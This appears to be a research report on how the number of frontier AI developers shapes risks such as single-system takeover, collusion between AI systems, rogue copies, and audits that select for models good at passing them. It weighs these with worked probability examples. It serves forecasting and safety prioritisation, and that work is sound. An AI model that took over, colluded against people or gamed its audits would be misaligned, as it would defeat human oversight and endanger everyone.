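When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut its safety enough to discourage the second team from trying to overtake it. If the leader's safety level is *s* and the gap between their capabilities is Δ, the second team could overtake only by reducing its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* is Δ ÷ *e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*. With *e* at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. More teams make a narrow gap more likely, which raises the danger.

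When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Adding teams makes every team less cautious, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. In the mild race the second effect is stronger, so five teams are safer than two.

In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that this could prevent agreements that would make everyone safer. Their clearest practical suggestion is to encourage teams to merge or to share their goals.

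#### What the model leaves out

In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the losers' systems cannot help restrain it. Extra teams raise the danger by making the winner less careful. The model therefore gives a reason why *p* might rise with the number of lineages, but it cannot show whether that increase outweighs the benefit of having an aligned rival. In the four-lineage example with independent failures, *p* could rise from 30% to 74% before the chance of all four failing reached the 30% risk of a single lineage. If failures were strongly correlated, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

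As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that a disaster affects all competitors equally. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the developer that ignores safety suffers the setback. That fits a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation, but not loss of control over AI, which would harm careful developers as well.

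### Later race models

Companies might keep racing even when winning has lost most of its value. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which companies cut spending on safety until winning is barely worthwhile. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, every firm races even though each expects to be worse off once somebody builds AGI.

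Merging firms can therefore help, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it improves welfare only in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much difference the number of developers makes. His model covers the transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research.

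| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The numbers for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce them. The other rows show what the model implies given those assumptions.

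The table also separates racing from the urn argument, because Gan assumes that more developers create no extra danger if they all work at the same pace. When he instead lets each new developer add its own danger, individual developers sometimes race less hard, but the total risk still rises as the number grows from one to five. No developer's AI can protect people from another's in this model, so, like the older race model, it covers only one side of the question.

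Gan finds that the race would stop if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No developer could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and foreign competitors would benefit too. Publication might also make the lineages more alike, and if developers published weights as well as research, rogue populations would be more likely.

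### Whether several developers have to race

In these models, competition is dangerous mainly because the developers cannot agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can adjust their speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, the model has one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both slow down. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour slowing down, but a race remains possible even when safety progress is very fast.

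According to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms in this model to keep a slow pace. The firms can respond to each other over time, so information lets them check whether a rival is keeping its side of a deal. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information applies to a different situation, in which teams choose only once and cut safety when they know a rival is close. Publishing the capabilities of rival developers may therefore be useful when they have an agreement but dangerous otherwise.

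*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that racing is not even in a country's own interest. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have only half as long to study and use the models at each level of capability. This is the paper's reply to supporters of racing, who often say that slowing down would slow safety research too, because that research needs more capable models. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if racing keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. Laws and treaties would still take time, however capable the AI is.

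They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then lower the payoff when both race because of the extra danger, and the payoff for racing alone because they doubt the winner could dominate everyone else. The table below shows the resulting payoffs, with country A's first.

| | B does not race | B races |
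|---|---|---|
| A does not race | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this table, A no longer gains by racing if B does not race, but it loses nothing either, and it does better by racing if B races. The case for restraint therefore depends on A's choice influencing B's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They also recommend agreements with inspections and penalties, but take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

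*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. If so, several lineages in one country may be less dangerous than several in rival countries, because a single government can impose the same rules on all its developers, though it may not have done so. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan notes that it provides for safety controls and audits without limiting how fast the companies develop AI.

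### One Western project or several

Forethought's main conclusion is that it is very unclear whether merging Western AGI development into one project would be a good idea. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow that race without a merger. A merger could either ease or intensify competition with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. It might also be politically difficult to pause a project created to beat China, even when a pause was most needed.

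Forethought's best guess rests mainly on the risk of power concentration. A single project would have no Western competitor to expose wrongdoing and less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would also work closely with the US government, so a small group could more easily stage a coup. Rules could limit the project's power, but Forethought doubts the project would keep obeying them once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

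This is weak evidence that more lineages reduce the risk of misalignment. Forethought thinks centralisation would not reduce that risk much, because competition with China would probably intensify and governments could regulate several Western companies. It also puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%. If a merger cut this risk by a fifth, it would take one percentage point off a 5% risk, which the greater danger of a coup could easily outweigh, but ten points off a 50% risk. Someone who thinks the risk is high could therefore accept most of Forethought's analysis and still prefer a single project. Forethought acknowledges that its conclusion might change if AI takeover or the spread of dangerous technology mattered more than it thinks.

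It also predicts that how well projects are run will matter more than how many there are, so it suggests compromises. For example, a central project could train the basic models and let private companies adapt and sell them. Or the leading company could be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Both arrangements would spread power among more companies, but companies that built their products on the same weights would still belong to one lineage.

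## Weighing threat models by the probability of each structure

A government may be able to influence how many lineages there are. Researchers mostly can't, and they have to decide which threats to work on before they know what the industry will look like. They therefore need to combine how likely each industry structure is with how likely each threat would be within it.

### The rule

The probability of a threat is a weighted sum over the possible structures:

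P(threat) = P(one) × P(threat | one) + P(few) × P(threat | few) + P(diffuse) × P(threat | diffuse)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, P(collusion | few) is the probability that collusion causes a catastrophe if a few lineages have frontier capability. The formula is the law of total probability. It holds whenever exactly one of the structures occurs, so two people who get different answers must disagree about the inputs. The structures also have to describe the same moment, such as when AI first becomes able to cause a misalignment catastrophe.

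Adding up the risks from different threats also assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive, but a real catastrophe may combine several. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two systems collude and then hand power to a single successor, which could count as collusion or as takeover by one system. One way to avoid double counting is to assign each catastrophe to the threat that first made it irreversible.

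### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 15% to a world with one lineage, 60% to a world with a few lineages, and 25% to a diffuse world. The table shows how likely they think each threat would be in each world. "Selection" includes gradual loss of control.

| Threat | One lineage | A few lineages | Diffuse |
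|---|---|---|---|
| Single takeover | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Collusion | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Conflict | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Rogue population | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Selection | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The two zeros are simplifications. A joint takeover by copies of one model counts as a single takeover. But copies with opposing roles could fight each other, so a more careful table would give conflict a small probability even with one lineage.

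For single takeover, the rule gives

0.15 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.030 + 0.036 + 0.0025 = 0.0685

or about 6.9%. The next table does the same for every threat and shows how many percentage points come from each structure.

| Threat | From one lineage | From a few | From diffuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single takeover | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.25 | 6.9% |
| Collusion | 0 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
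| Conflict | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| Rogue population | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.9% |
| Selection | 0.15 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.5% |

Over half of the takeover risk comes from worlds with a few lineages, because such a world is four times as likely as a one-lineage world. This outweighs the fact that a takeover is more than three times as likely in a one-lineage world. If this person learned for certain that there would be a few lineages, their estimate of takeover risk would fall only from 6.9% to 6%, and takeover would still be their largest risk.

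### Which inputs drive the ranking

Now suppose the same person comes to expect more diffusion and changes the structure probabilities to 5%, 45% and 50%, leaving everything else alone.

| Threat | With 15%, 60%, 25% | With 5%, 45%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Single takeover | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Collusion | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Conflict | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Rogue population | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Selection | 3.5% | 4.4% |

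Selection becomes a larger risk than single takeover, but the total risk hardly changes, falling from about 17% to 16%. Most of the fall in takeover risk comes from moving 10 points of probability from the one-lineage world to the diffuse world. This cuts takeover risk by 1.9 points, because the chance of takeover is 20% in the one-lineage world and 1% in the diffuse world. Moving 15 points from the world with a few lineages cuts it by only about 0.75 points. An estimate of takeover risk is therefore very sensitive to the probability of a one-lineage world, even when that probability is small. The risks of collusion and conflict barely change, because the diffuse world adds roughly as much of each as the world with a few lineages loses.

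The new ranking is fragile. If the chance of takeover with a few lineages were 6.5% instead of 6%, takeover would rank first again. Doubling that chance to 12% would add 3.6 points to takeover risk under the original structure probabilities, more than the change in those probabilities subtracted. Few people could justify choosing 6% over 12%. Forecasters should therefore try a range of values for both the probability of each structure and the chance of each threat under it, and should not read much into a gap of a fraction of a point between two threats.

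### Errors that the rule helps to avoid

#### Matching each structure to one threat

Someone using the simple mapping might count takeover only in one-lineage worlds, collusion and conflict only in worlds with a few lineages, and rogue populations and selection only in diffuse worlds. With the original numbers, this would lower the estimated risk from takeover from 6.9% to 3%, from selection from 3.5% to 1.5%, and in total from 17% to about 10%, leaving out roughly two-fifths of the risk.

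A related mistake is to equate a threat's importance with the probability of the structure that produces it. In the example, there is a 60% chance of a few lineages, but collusion and conflict account for about 29% of the total risk.

#### Ignoring the lead

The 6% chance of takeover with a few lineages is an average over very different situations. Suppose a third of these worlds have a leader far enough ahead to act before its rivals can respond, and that the chance of takeover is 14% in those worlds and 2% in the rest. The average is 6%, but more than three-quarters of the takeover risk comes from the worlds with such a leader.

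If new evidence made long leads much rarer, so that worlds with a long lead got 5 of the 60 points and worlds with a short lead got 55, total takeover risk would fall to about 5%. If worlds with a long lead got 50 points, it would rise to about 10%. The number of lineages is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who expects leads to vary a lot should split this structure in two and give each part its own probabilities. The risk estimate for long leads should also account for any extra safety work the leader has time to do.

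Rogue populations need a different split of probabilities across structures, because they depend more on whether capable weights are public or easy to steal than on how far apart the two best closed models are.

#### Treating the structure as fixed

The structure may change while AI is becoming dangerous. A leading developer whose models do most of its research could pull far ahead of its rivals, a government could merge its country's developers, or a leak could give thousands of people a closed model's weights. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff story, for example, starts with many systems and ends with one.

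Suppose the 60% for a few lineages describes the moment when AI begins to automate AI research, and in a quarter of those worlds only one lineage is still competitive by the time a takeover is possible. The structure probabilities are then 30%, 45% and 25%, and takeover risk rises from 6.9% to about 9%. This correction counts the same danger twice if the 6% already included cases where one lineage pulls ahead.

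The threats may also arrive at different times. A group of copies could become able to survive without human help years before any system could overpower governments. A forecaster might then use the more diffuse set of probabilities for rogue populations, which gives 3.0%, and the original set for takeover, which gives 6.9%. The takeover figure would apply only if no rogue population had already caused a catastrophe, but accounting for this would lower it only slightly, to about 6.6%.

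Threats can change the structure too. If a rogue population did serious damage without causing a catastrophe, governments might ban the publication of capable weights, which would make a diffuse world less likely.

#### Using today's count

Three lineages were close together at the top in November 2026, but the weight given to each threat model should depend on how many there will be when AI can cause a catastrophe. If today's structure has a 15% chance of ending each year, it has a 44% chance of lasting five years. If the annual chance of ending is 5%, it has a 77% chance of lasting that long.

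The evidence on how the number of independent lineages might change is mixed. According to the OECD, developers have repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities and prices have fallen, but structural risks to competition remain. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Developers with competitive models might then disappear for financial reasons.

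Today's count can also be too low for threats that depend on a fixed level of capability, such as rogue populations. Open models are about four months behind the frontier, so thousands of people could soon have an ability that only three developers had at first. For these threats, a forecaster should count everyone who has passed the dangerous threshold rather than only the leading developers.

### Scenarios for the future market

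*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, which depend on how interchangeable AI models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz focuses mainly on what each future would mean for Europe's economy, so the last column below is this report's interpretation.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Money needed | Closest structure |
|---|---|---|---|
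| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Diffuse |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | A few lineages, closely matched |
| Big AI | No | A lot | A few lineages, perhaps with larger gaps |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose models | Little | Different leaders in different fields |

In Generic AI, capable models become much cheaper to train and run, and come to resemble medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. In Big AI, each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last.

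Specialized Frontiers does not fit the three structures well. In it, general-purpose models are much alike, but some companies keep a lasting advantage in particular fields because they have data that nobody else has. The number of lineages that matter would depend on the threat. One developer might be far ahead in biology and another in hacking, and perhaps neither would have the combination of skills that a takeover requires.

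Two models may also be interchangeable to customers because they write equally good software at the same price, even though only one has a hidden goal. Or they may be interchangeable because their developers use nearly the same methods, which makes them more likely to share faults. A forecaster would need separate evidence of independence before treating the companies in Brent Crude AI as checks on one another.

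Gahntz finds that companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four futures. If thousands of people in a diffuse world have capable models but most of them rent hardware from a few large companies, those companies could help find and shut down rogue copies. A rogue population would then be less likely to succeed than if hardware were as widely spread as the models.

He also argues that only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI companies. However, investors may pay a high price for a small chance of enormous profits, so the valuations do not show how likely they think Big AI is, with its few lineages and lasting advantages.

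These scenarios leave out how fast AI improves, which affects how much a lead of a few months matters. CFG, a European think tank, charts five scenarios by speed of progress and by how concentrated frontier development is. CFG's *AI preparedness* lists them as a plateau in progress, a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement, consolidation of the market, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation.

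Both sets of scenarios are more useful for checking whether a list of structures has left something out than for assigning probabilities. The three structures in the worked example, for instance, omit a world where different fields have different leaders. The scenarios in either set should not be given equal probabilities of 25% or 20% each. Gahntz advises governments to plan for several futures instead of betting on one, and CFG chose the scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking.

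### The 2026 Delphi study

Surveys provide probabilities, but usually of threats rather than structures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk in their areas of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how much harm they expected from it over the next five years.

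The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, if companies and governments add no new precautions.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

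AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones had about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm, which fell to 9% in a second scenario with practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with those precautions, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing such harm.

These figures are much too high to use as probabilities of misalignment catastrophe. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and people could recover from such a loss. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

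The categories do not match the threats in the worked example either. One category, "multi-agent risks", covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures, and the category for misaligned goals does not distinguish one system from several. Competitive dynamics causes other risks, so in the weighting rule it belongs in the probabilities within each structure. A separate row for it would count some catastrophes twice. The study's figures also cannot be added together, because the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which would total at least 180%.

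Putting such figures into the rule would also weight them by industry structure twice. When an expert gives a risk a 17% chance, that figure already reflects the expert's beliefs about the future of the industry, so it shouldn't be used as the probability within a world of a few lineages and then multiplied by the probability of that world. An overall estimate works better as a check. If someone's inputs produce a total risk of 17% but they would have said 5% when asked directly, at least one of their judgements needs to change.

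Some of the experts' written comments concern structure. One thought the next five years were more likely to bring "a growing ecosystem of many narrow" agents than a single superintelligence, and so expected many smaller failures. This expert spread their points more evenly across the levels of harm than they would have for one system that was either safe or catastrophic. Another was less worried about a sudden takeoff by the first human-level AI than about many agents that coordinate faster than people can oversee them. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off. The same expert also listed misaligned goals as a top concern, for "classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", which suggests that they took the older story of a single powerful system seriously.

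Saeri and colleagues chose the published comments partly because they expressed views several experts shared, but did not count how many experts held each view. The comments are evidence that some experts expect many systems, but a forecaster can't use them to decide whether to give that outcome a probability of 30% or 80%. Many agents could also come from a few lineages, or even one, so an expert who expects millions of agents may not expect a diffuse world. The experts wrote before the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which might have changed some of their answers.

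### The 2021 survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), from the early debate over takeover stories, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much people can disagree about threats. The survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The average answers were close together, as were the medians, which were 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios described and 20% for "other scenarios".

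Individual answers were much further apart. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a 0–6 scale. Of those who replied, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may simply have come to think other scenarios would happen first.

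Survey respondents were asked for each scenario's share of the total risk, which can also be calculated in the worked example. Single takeover makes up about 40% of the total risk with the original structure probabilities and 26% with the more diffuse set. Two researchers could therefore agree on how dangerous each threat is within each structure and still give different shares, because they assign different probabilities to the structures.

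Clarke and colleagues advise caution about the results, partly because the scenarios were not fully exclusive. A new survey could avoid some of this difficulty by asking respondents first how likely each structure is at a stated level of AI capability, then how likely each threat is within that structure. Researchers who disagreed about the probability of each structure could look for evidence about costs, leads and open models, which is easier to find than evidence about how a misaligned superintelligence would behave.

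## What the weights imply for priorities

The most likely threat isn't always the best one to work on next. Hundreds of researchers may already be studying it, or the people who could prevent it may ignore researchers' advice. A less likely threat might have an easy remedy that nobody has tried.

### The value of the next researcher

For a single threat, a simple version of the rule is

value of one more researcher = *P* × *t* × *a* ÷ *E*

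where *P* is the probability of the threat, *E* is the number of researchers already working on it, and *a* is the chance that the people who need to act on the results will do so. If they do act, a 1% increase in the research reduces the threat by *t*%. Dividing by *E* allows for diminishing returns, since one more person adds 10% to a team of ten but only 0.2% to a field of 500. If *t* or *a* differs between industry structures, one can calculate the value for each structure separately and add the results.

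The probabilities below come from the worked example of threats weighted by structure. The other numbers are invented.

| | Single takeover | Rogue population |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (*P*) | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Reduction from 1% more research (*t*) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Chance that people act on it (*a*) | 50% | 50% |
| Researchers already at work (*E*) | 500 | 50 |
| Risk removed by one more researcher | 0.0014 points | 0.0019 points |

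The next researcher should work on rogue populations, even though takeover is more than three times as likely and responds better to research. Once about 19 more people have joined the work on rogue populations, the next one would do as much good working on takeover. With these numbers, the best split of the existing 550 researchers is about 483 on takeover and 67 on rogue populations.

It is hard to measure how neglected a threat is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on technical approaches to the first two. This is some evidence that developers pay less attention to structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, but academics or governments may be studying them.

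What people can influence depends on their position. Redwood Research's plan for extreme risks, for example, is written for a developer and does not directly apply to governments, non-profits or outside researchers. An engineer at a leading company and a civil servant could therefore agree about every probability and still be right to work on different things.

### Which work pays in which world

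The entries in this table are rough judgements about where each kind of work would do the most good.

| Work | One lineage | A few lineages | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning and auditing the leading system | Very useful, since no rival can restrain it | Useful, especially if the leader is far ahead | Useful if the methods are cheap enough to spread |
| Independent evaluators | The main outside check | Can also compare developers | Cannot test every version |
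| Sharing incidents between developers | Little use | Very useful | Reaches only known developers |
| Diverse safety methods | Useful as backups for each other | Useful if one aligned lineage can protect people | Hard to arrange |
| Research on cooperation between AI systems | Useful if copies have different aims | Very useful, but may help collusion | Some use |
| Securing model weights | Useful | Useful | Little use once equally capable weights are public |
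| Defences against rogue populations | Useful after a theft | Useful after a theft or publication | Very useful |

#### Alignment and audits

Each developer can audit its own models without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic has described a process in which researchers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. If they see warning signs, they try to work out roughly what caused them, rewind the later part of training as far as necessary, and try again.

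Suppose each training attempt has an independent 30% chance of producing a misaligned model, and the audits catch 80% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. The first model to pass has about an 8% chance of being misaligned. But the attempts would not be independent if the training method were at fault. A developer that retrains until a model passes might also select one that is good at passing audits, much as Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to pass his test.

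The cost of an alignment method matters more when there are several developers. A monopolist might accept a method that doubles the cost of training, while a company in a race might accept only 1% extra. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a leader that finds a cheap method can share it, which may lead to a world with many aligned AIs. If the method stays expensive, competitors that are racing hard will not use it, and the leader has to outrun them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. In a world with a few lineages, research that makes a known method cheaper could therefore be worth more than research that makes it slightly more reliable.

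#### Evaluators and shared incidents

With one lineage, no competitor has both the skill and the motive to expose faults, so independent evaluators have to expose them. With several lineages, evaluators can also warn one developer about a problem they found at another. In a diffuse world, evaluators can test a model when its developer publishes it, but not the thousands of versions that other people retrain.

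Developers can share incidents directly too, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Companies can also learn from each other's ordinary practices. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, but a company that adopted the best practices of all the rated companies would have scored 59%. The ratings measure what companies do, though, so the 24-point difference is weak evidence of how much safer their models would be.

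#### Diverse safety methods

*We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises Google's safety plan of April 2025 for depending on at least eight conditions that must all hold. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding, there is a 43% chance that all eight do. If there were instead three independent methods that could each prevent a catastrophe alone, and each had a 50% chance of working, there would be an 88% chance that at least one worked. Some of Google's conditions do allow for alternatives. For example, one holds if the AI that helps with alignment is aligned, or if people can easily spot that it isn't.

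Using several methods on one model helps in any structure. Having each lineage use a different method is riskier, because some developers may have to give up the best method available. Suppose four lineages each have a 30% chance of misalignment, including a 10% chance that a common cause misaligns all of them. If using different methods removes the common cause but raises each lineage's total chance of misalignment to 40%, the probability that all four are misaligned falls from 10% to about 3%, but the probability that at least one is misaligned rises from 67% to 87%. Diversity between lineages therefore makes people safer only if an aligned lineage can protect them from a misaligned one.

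#### Cooperation research

Research on how AI systems bargain and keep promises matters most when a few systems could fight. But a method that lets two systems make a binding agreement not to fight may also let them make one against people. In the worked example, the risk is 2.7% from collusion and 2.3% from conflict. If such a method cut the risk from conflict by a fifth and raised the risk from collusion by a fifth, the effects would almost cancel. Researchers could favour methods that work only when people can read the agreement, although a system trying to collude would have a reason to avoid them.

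#### Weights and rogue populations

Securing a model's weights is worthwhile as long as the model is better than the public ones. Forethought recommends research that would make strong security cheaper, partly because several companies could then afford protection that might otherwise be available only to one large project. Once equally capable weights are public, defenders have to work on the later stages instead, for example by improving identity checks at cloud providers and replacing household devices that no longer get updates. This work needs cooperation from cloud companies and manufacturers, but not from the people who launch rogue copies.

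### Robust choices and bets

A robust choice does a reasonable amount of good under every structure, while a bet does a lot of good under one and little under the others. Suppose a grant-maker can fund one of three projects. The first cuts the chance of takeover by a tenth in one-lineage worlds. The second cuts the risk from rogue populations by a fifth in diffuse worlds. The third, a system for reporting incidents to governments, cuts every threat by 2% in every world. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each project would remove, using the threat probabilities from the worked example.

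| Project | With structures at 15%, 60%, 25% | With structures at 10%, 60%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a monopolist's system | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Defences against rogue populations | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Incident reporting | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Moving five points of probability from one lineage to diffuse capability reverses the order of the two bets, but it hardly changes the value of incident reporting. Few forecasters could defend a difference of five points, so incident reporting is the more robust choice, though not necessarily a good one. If it cut every threat by only 1%, it would remove 0.17 points under either forecast, less than either bet would remove.

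Climate researchers have a similar problem. Gambhir and Lempert argue that governments should look for emissions-cutting plans that can withstand many kinds of shock, such as a pandemic or an energy crisis, by identifying each plan's vulnerabilities in advance. For AI, this would mean asking which structure would make a project useless and whether a small change could fix that. For example, an auditing tool that depends on a monopolist's private software might be easy to adapt for other developers.

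#### Slow takeoffs with many developers

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, once debated whether alignment research is robust in this sense. Some had expected a fast takeoff with one winner and only one attempt at alignment. They prioritized solving alignment as rigorously as possible and getting the few leading laboratories to care about safety. When a slow takeoff with several developers began to look more likely, some thought a rigorous solution would matter less and competition would matter more. They also feared that a trillion-dollar company would not give up 10% of its budget for safety, though a small laboratory might.

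Alignment researchers replied that their work was a top priority in either case. Even a slow takeoff of ten years may be too short to find a solution and persuade every developer to use it. Others doubted that large companies would be harder to persuade, because a slow takeoff would allow time for small accidents that frighten customers and regulators. Both sides accepted that alignment research would remain important. They disagreed mainly about which kind to do and how much effort should go into reducing competition instead.

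### Greenblatt's case for short leads and little political will

Greenblatt thinks effort should go mainly into Plan C, in which a company has at most a few months to spend on safety, and Plan D, in which only a small team inside the company cares about safety. In Plan D, the work would include getting useful safety research out of AI systems and preparing to hand over to AIs that are plausibly safe. Plan C also aims for a quick handover, even if the methods are makeshift.

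The marginal-value rule helps explain this. Greenblatt originally put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. If the chance of Plan D is 45% and the chance of Plan A is 10% (both numbers are made up for illustration), Plan D contributes about 20 percentage points to the total risk and Plan A less than one. Plan E is more dangerous than either, but hardly anyone in that world would use the research, so the main task there is to create political will.

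*The current bottleneck is political will* objects that this kind of analysis treats political will as fixed, although people could increase it. With the same numbers, research that cuts the risk under Plan D by a fiftieth lowers the total risk by about 0.4 percentage points. Advocates could match this by moving about one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to roughly 19%, though he now defines the plans slightly differently. With that estimate, advocates would have to move about 1.6 points to match the research.

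Nobody knows how much advocacy it would take to do that. The essay reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and that the number has doubled about every five and a half months. But discussing a risk is a much smaller step than signing a treaty with China. The essay also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion known, changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, and it concludes that advocates have to repeat themselves. Its best argument under the marginal-value rule is that advocacy is neglected, with about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and warns readers to take that into account.

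Advocacy can also backfire. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, worries that acting early will lock in bad rules. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can encourage people to race or to found new laboratories, as happened with OpenAI. If he is right, a campaign meant to slow AI down could increase the number of independent lineages.

Greenblatt also plans for better worlds. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names him and five others as authors of the scenario that sets out Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that plan as plausible enough to aim for. The roadmap for Plan C also prioritizes buying time throughout, for example by using AI to develop ways of checking that countries are keeping an agreement. That work would be useful under Plan C and would make Plans A and B easier to reach, so it is more robust than most alternatives.

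### Changing the structure itself

Governments can also try to change the number of lineages, but Forethought would rather they improved whichever structure they get, because it is easier to tell whether a project is well run than how many projects there should be. If there are several projects, for instance, governments could require a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. Forethought also favours work that would help whether there is one project or several, such as finding ways to stop anyone from building secret loyalties into an AI.

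Forethought acknowledges a weakness in this advice. The good versions of both structures depend on the US government doing its job well. A government that would run one project badly would probably also regulate several badly, so improving whichever structure exists may be as hard as choosing the right one.

A policy that changes the structure usually reduces some threats and increases others. Suppose a merger of developers in the worked example moves 20 percentage points of probability from a few lineages to one.

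| Threat | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single takeover | +2.8 |
| Collusion | −0.8 |
| Conflict | −0.6 |
| Rogue population | −0.1 |
| Selection | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.9 |

The merger would clearly reduce the risks from collusion and conflict, but it would increase the total risk unless it also made the remaining project safer. The total risk would stay the same if the extra time for safety work reduced the chance of takeover in the merged worlds from 20% to 15.5%.

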